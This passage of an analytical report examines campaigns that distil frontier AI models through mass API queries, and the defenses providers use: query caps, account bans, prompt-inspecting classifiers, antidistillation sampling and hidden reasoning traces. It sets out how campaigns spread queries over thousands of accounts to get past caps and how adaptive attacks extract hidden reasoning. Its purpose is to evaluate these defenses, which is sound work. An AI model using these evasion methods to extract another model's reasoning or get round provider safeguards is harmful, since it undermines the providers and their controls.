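Only Epoch AI's measurements on this list are direct evidence of an effect. The companies' behavior shows they expect a benefit, but a small one might be enough if access is cheap. The shortage of data suppliers could also lead developers to generate more data with their own models.

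Lambert agrees that hundreds of billions of tokens could meaningfully improve a model's later training. He says a developer without its own data for some skill can make large gains from a stronger model's answers. But he doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the companies' success. His best argument is that in reinforcement learning, a student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them. He also points out that answers from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, so a developer has to do considerable research to use them well.

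Lambert's argument is weaker when the teacher grades attempts that the student generates itself. He considered it very unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude this way during a live training run, because its access was spread over so many accounts. Interconnects estimates that the 150,000 exchanges would probably have almost no effect on DeepSeek's next model.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, builds on the same figure, noting that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models were among the strongest in China. This suggests a company can build models this strong with little help from Claude. He still considers distillation's contribution unknown and wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study it before Congress adopts strong measures.

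Sokhansanj's example became less clear in September, when Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek 12.1 million exchanges made over two weeks in July. Those exchanges can't explain the strength of models that DeepSeek had released earlier, so his argument still holds for those models. But DeepSeek may also have queried other companies' models, or made queries to Claude that Anthropic missed. Sokhansanj also wrote that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning, but Anthropic's September report claimed that Moonshot had.

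Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells access to its models and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Lambert builds open models and says his team relied heavily on text generated by other models.

A direct test would require a developer to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale. Outsiders also lack the accused companies' starting models and training data. OpenAI's comparison of student models is not such a test, because all of the students learned from the teacher in some form.

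According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on software tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if software skills are easier to copy, but so could a decision to spend limited computing power on skills that customers pay for. Distillation probably contributed somewhat to the Chinese models' coding and tool use, but how far behind the companies would be without it is unknown.

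### Fewer queries per account

Query limits reduce how quickly a rival can make the queries it needs, but they don't change the task's query complexity. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists usage caps, account bans and charges for blocked queries among Anthropic's measures. The published figures show how much a per-account cap could restrict each campaign.

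| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, one operation | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| OpenAI's July peak | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

If a provider had allowed each account 100 queries a day, Alibaba's 3,500 accounts could have made 350,000 a day, and the 151 million exchanges would have taken 14 months instead of three. The same cap would not have affected the last two campaigns in the table. It would have restricted honest programmers, who can easily send more than 100 requests a day.

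A cap protects much less against a small campaign. At 100 queries per account per day, a rival with 3,500 accounts could still collect 800,000 answers, the size of DeepSeek's own distillation set, in less than three days. A single account could collect 1,000 in ten days, as many examples as some open experiments used to train a strong student model.

The cap therefore has to be combined with a limit on the number of accounts. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. At the peak rate in the table, an Alibaba account could make about 70 exchanges in two hours. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

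These measures can reduce the provider's revenue and block legitimate customers. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. That is plausible, since the Alibaba exchanges alone would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens at Lambert's rate. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block, and Clubic notes that the filters sometimes block legitimate ones. Anthropic puts the rate of such errors below 0.1%, but at that rate a service that received 100 million legitimate requests a day could still wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

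A provider may also be unable to count all the queries to its own model. Cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to the same models and promise customers not to share prompts or outputs with the models' developers. CNAS also points out that once one Chinese developer has trained on an American model's answers, others can learn from that developer's model. They may then acquire part of the American model's abilities without querying it.

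### Defenses that only inspect queries

Providers try to identify distillers by their prompts. Anthropic's classifiers look for large numbers of similar prompts concentrated on a few valuable skills. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2022), Ari Karchmer asked whether a defense of this kind could ever be proven to work.

In his model, an inspector reads all of a customer's queries and decides whether to accept the customer. The inspector can be any efficient program, and it should meet two conditions:

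- Completeness means that it almost always accepts honest customers, whose inputs follow a known distribution.
- Soundness means that no efficient copier can get past it and still obtain an accurate copy of the teacher.

Karchmer proved that no efficient inspector can meet both conditions if the teacher is a function that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. The proof assumes that noisy parity is hard to learn from random examples, even in subexponential time.

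The proof uses an earlier result by Ran Canetti and Karchmer, who showed that some sets of chosen queries reveal such a tree to the copier but look like random inputs to every efficient program. An inspector that rejected these sets noticeably more often than honest customers' random inputs would itself be an efficient program that tells the two apart, and someone could use it to solve noisy parity. The inspector therefore has to treat both in nearly the same way, so it can't keep the tree from the copier without also denying honest customers access.

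In this theorem, the difficulty of noisy parity, usually an obstacle for the student, helps the copier by hiding the purpose of the queries from the inspector.

Karchmer also described a case in which inspection would stop the copier. The inspector accepts only queries that are no more useful to the copier than random examples, and the teacher is hard to learn from random examples. A provider could then rely on hardness results that cover random examples but not chosen queries, such as the one for ReLU networks with two hidden layers.

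The theorem has limited relevance to language models. No one can write down the distribution of honest prompts, and a language model is far more complex than a decision tree of moderate size. The theorem also leaves out what a provider knows about a customer besides the queries. CNAS lists payment details, account age and traffic origin as available signals, and Anthropic used evidence of this kind to identify the companies behind the February campaigns. The theorem still shows that a provider can't expect a general guarantee from inspecting prompts, however good its classifier is.

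### Altered outputs

A provider can also change its model's text to make it less useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider doesn't know the rival's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. For every possible next token, it estimates how much training on that token would increase the stand-in's loss on a set of test problems. If this estimate is Δ and the token's logit is z, the provider draws the token with a probability proportional to

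exp(z / T + λ·Δ)

where T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defense. At λ = 0, this is ordinary sampling.

Retraining the stand-in for every token would take far too long, so the provider makes a second version of it, with weights moved slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Δ is positive for tokens to which the second version assigns a higher probability than the original does. The provider only has to run two small models alongside the large one.

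For example, suppose the teacher assigns two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and Δ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second token's probability rises to 52% with λ = 0.5 and to 83% with λ = 2. A token that started at 0.1% would rise only to 0.7% even with λ = 2. The method therefore mostly affects choices between tokens that were already plausible, and the text remains readable.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems. Students trained on the altered traces did considerably worse than those trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher. A larger λ harmed the students more but also reduced the teacher's own accuracy.

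No theorem gives the number of altered answers a student would need to make up for the change. The provider also can't alter everything. Paying customers need correct final answers, and a student can learn from those. In studies published in 2026, including the one by Javaheri and colleagues, defenses of this type offered less protection against students that adapt to them.

### Hidden reasoning

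Hiding the reasoning trace changes what a rival gets from each query. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in late 2026 that they had made hidden traces much harder to extract, but they measured different things.

Anthropic described "early evidence" in October that new defenses had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times, this means distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The figure is more informative than a laboratory test in that it concerns actual campaigns. But Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so any distiller it missed would make the reduction look larger than it was. Clubic points out that the evidence is internal and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defenses will hold.

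OpenAI tested its defenses in November with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses. On average, 54.0% of the attacks on GPT-6 Astra under its old safeguards recovered reasoning from an earlier request, compared with 0.2% of those on GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, Asianet Newsable reports. The attacks came from six models, according to OKdiario.

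The first rate fell by a factor of 270 and the second by a factor of 25. A rival would presumably use whichever type of attack works better, so the smaller factor is the safer guide to the effect of the change. If attempts succeeded independently at the average rate, one success would take about four attempts before the change and 111 after it. Even at 111 attempts per trace, a campaign of many millions of requests could produce a large training set, so the provider also has to detect and ban the accounts. Real attacks may differ from those in the test, and a particular attack can succeed much more often than the average.

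In early July, independent researchers extracted hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Tom's Hardware, the same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report. This confirms that the companies fixed the known weaknesses, but it doesn't test the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published later.

#### What a smaller training set costs the student

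Neither company measured how much its defenses reduce a rival's final performance. An invented example shows what such a cut could mean. Suppose a student's test score rises by 5 points each time the number of reasoning traces grows tenfold:

score = 70 + 5 · log₁₀(n / 1,000,000)

A student trained on a million traces scores 70. A defense that cuts the number of traces by 90%, to 100,000, lowers the score to 65, and one that cuts it by 99%, to 10,000, lowers it to 60.

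The figure of 5 points is an assumption, and the true figure varies a great deal. DeepSeek's student leads the one trained on s1K-1.1 by either 5.5 or 0.6 points per tenfold increase in data, depending on which of its two reported scores is right. The gain per tenfold increase also changes with the amount of data. The substitute classifiers that Krishna and colleagues trained on random words gained 17 points when the number of queries rose from 39,000 to 393,000, but only about one point from the next tenfold increase. A rival with more data than its student can use would therefore lose little from a 90% cut, whereas one with barely enough could lose most of its gains.

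The formula also assumes that the rival has nothing to replace the missing traces. But the rival still receives answers and perhaps summaries, and it can continue with reinforcement learning, both of which would make the loss smaller than 5 to 10 points. In OpenAI's comparison, exact traces helped after reinforcement learning only at the largest computing budget.

A rival could also run its campaign for longer. If it used to collect enough traces in three months and now gets a tenth as many per month, it would need two and a half years. For a company such as MiniMax, which switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, the old model would have lost most of its value long before then.
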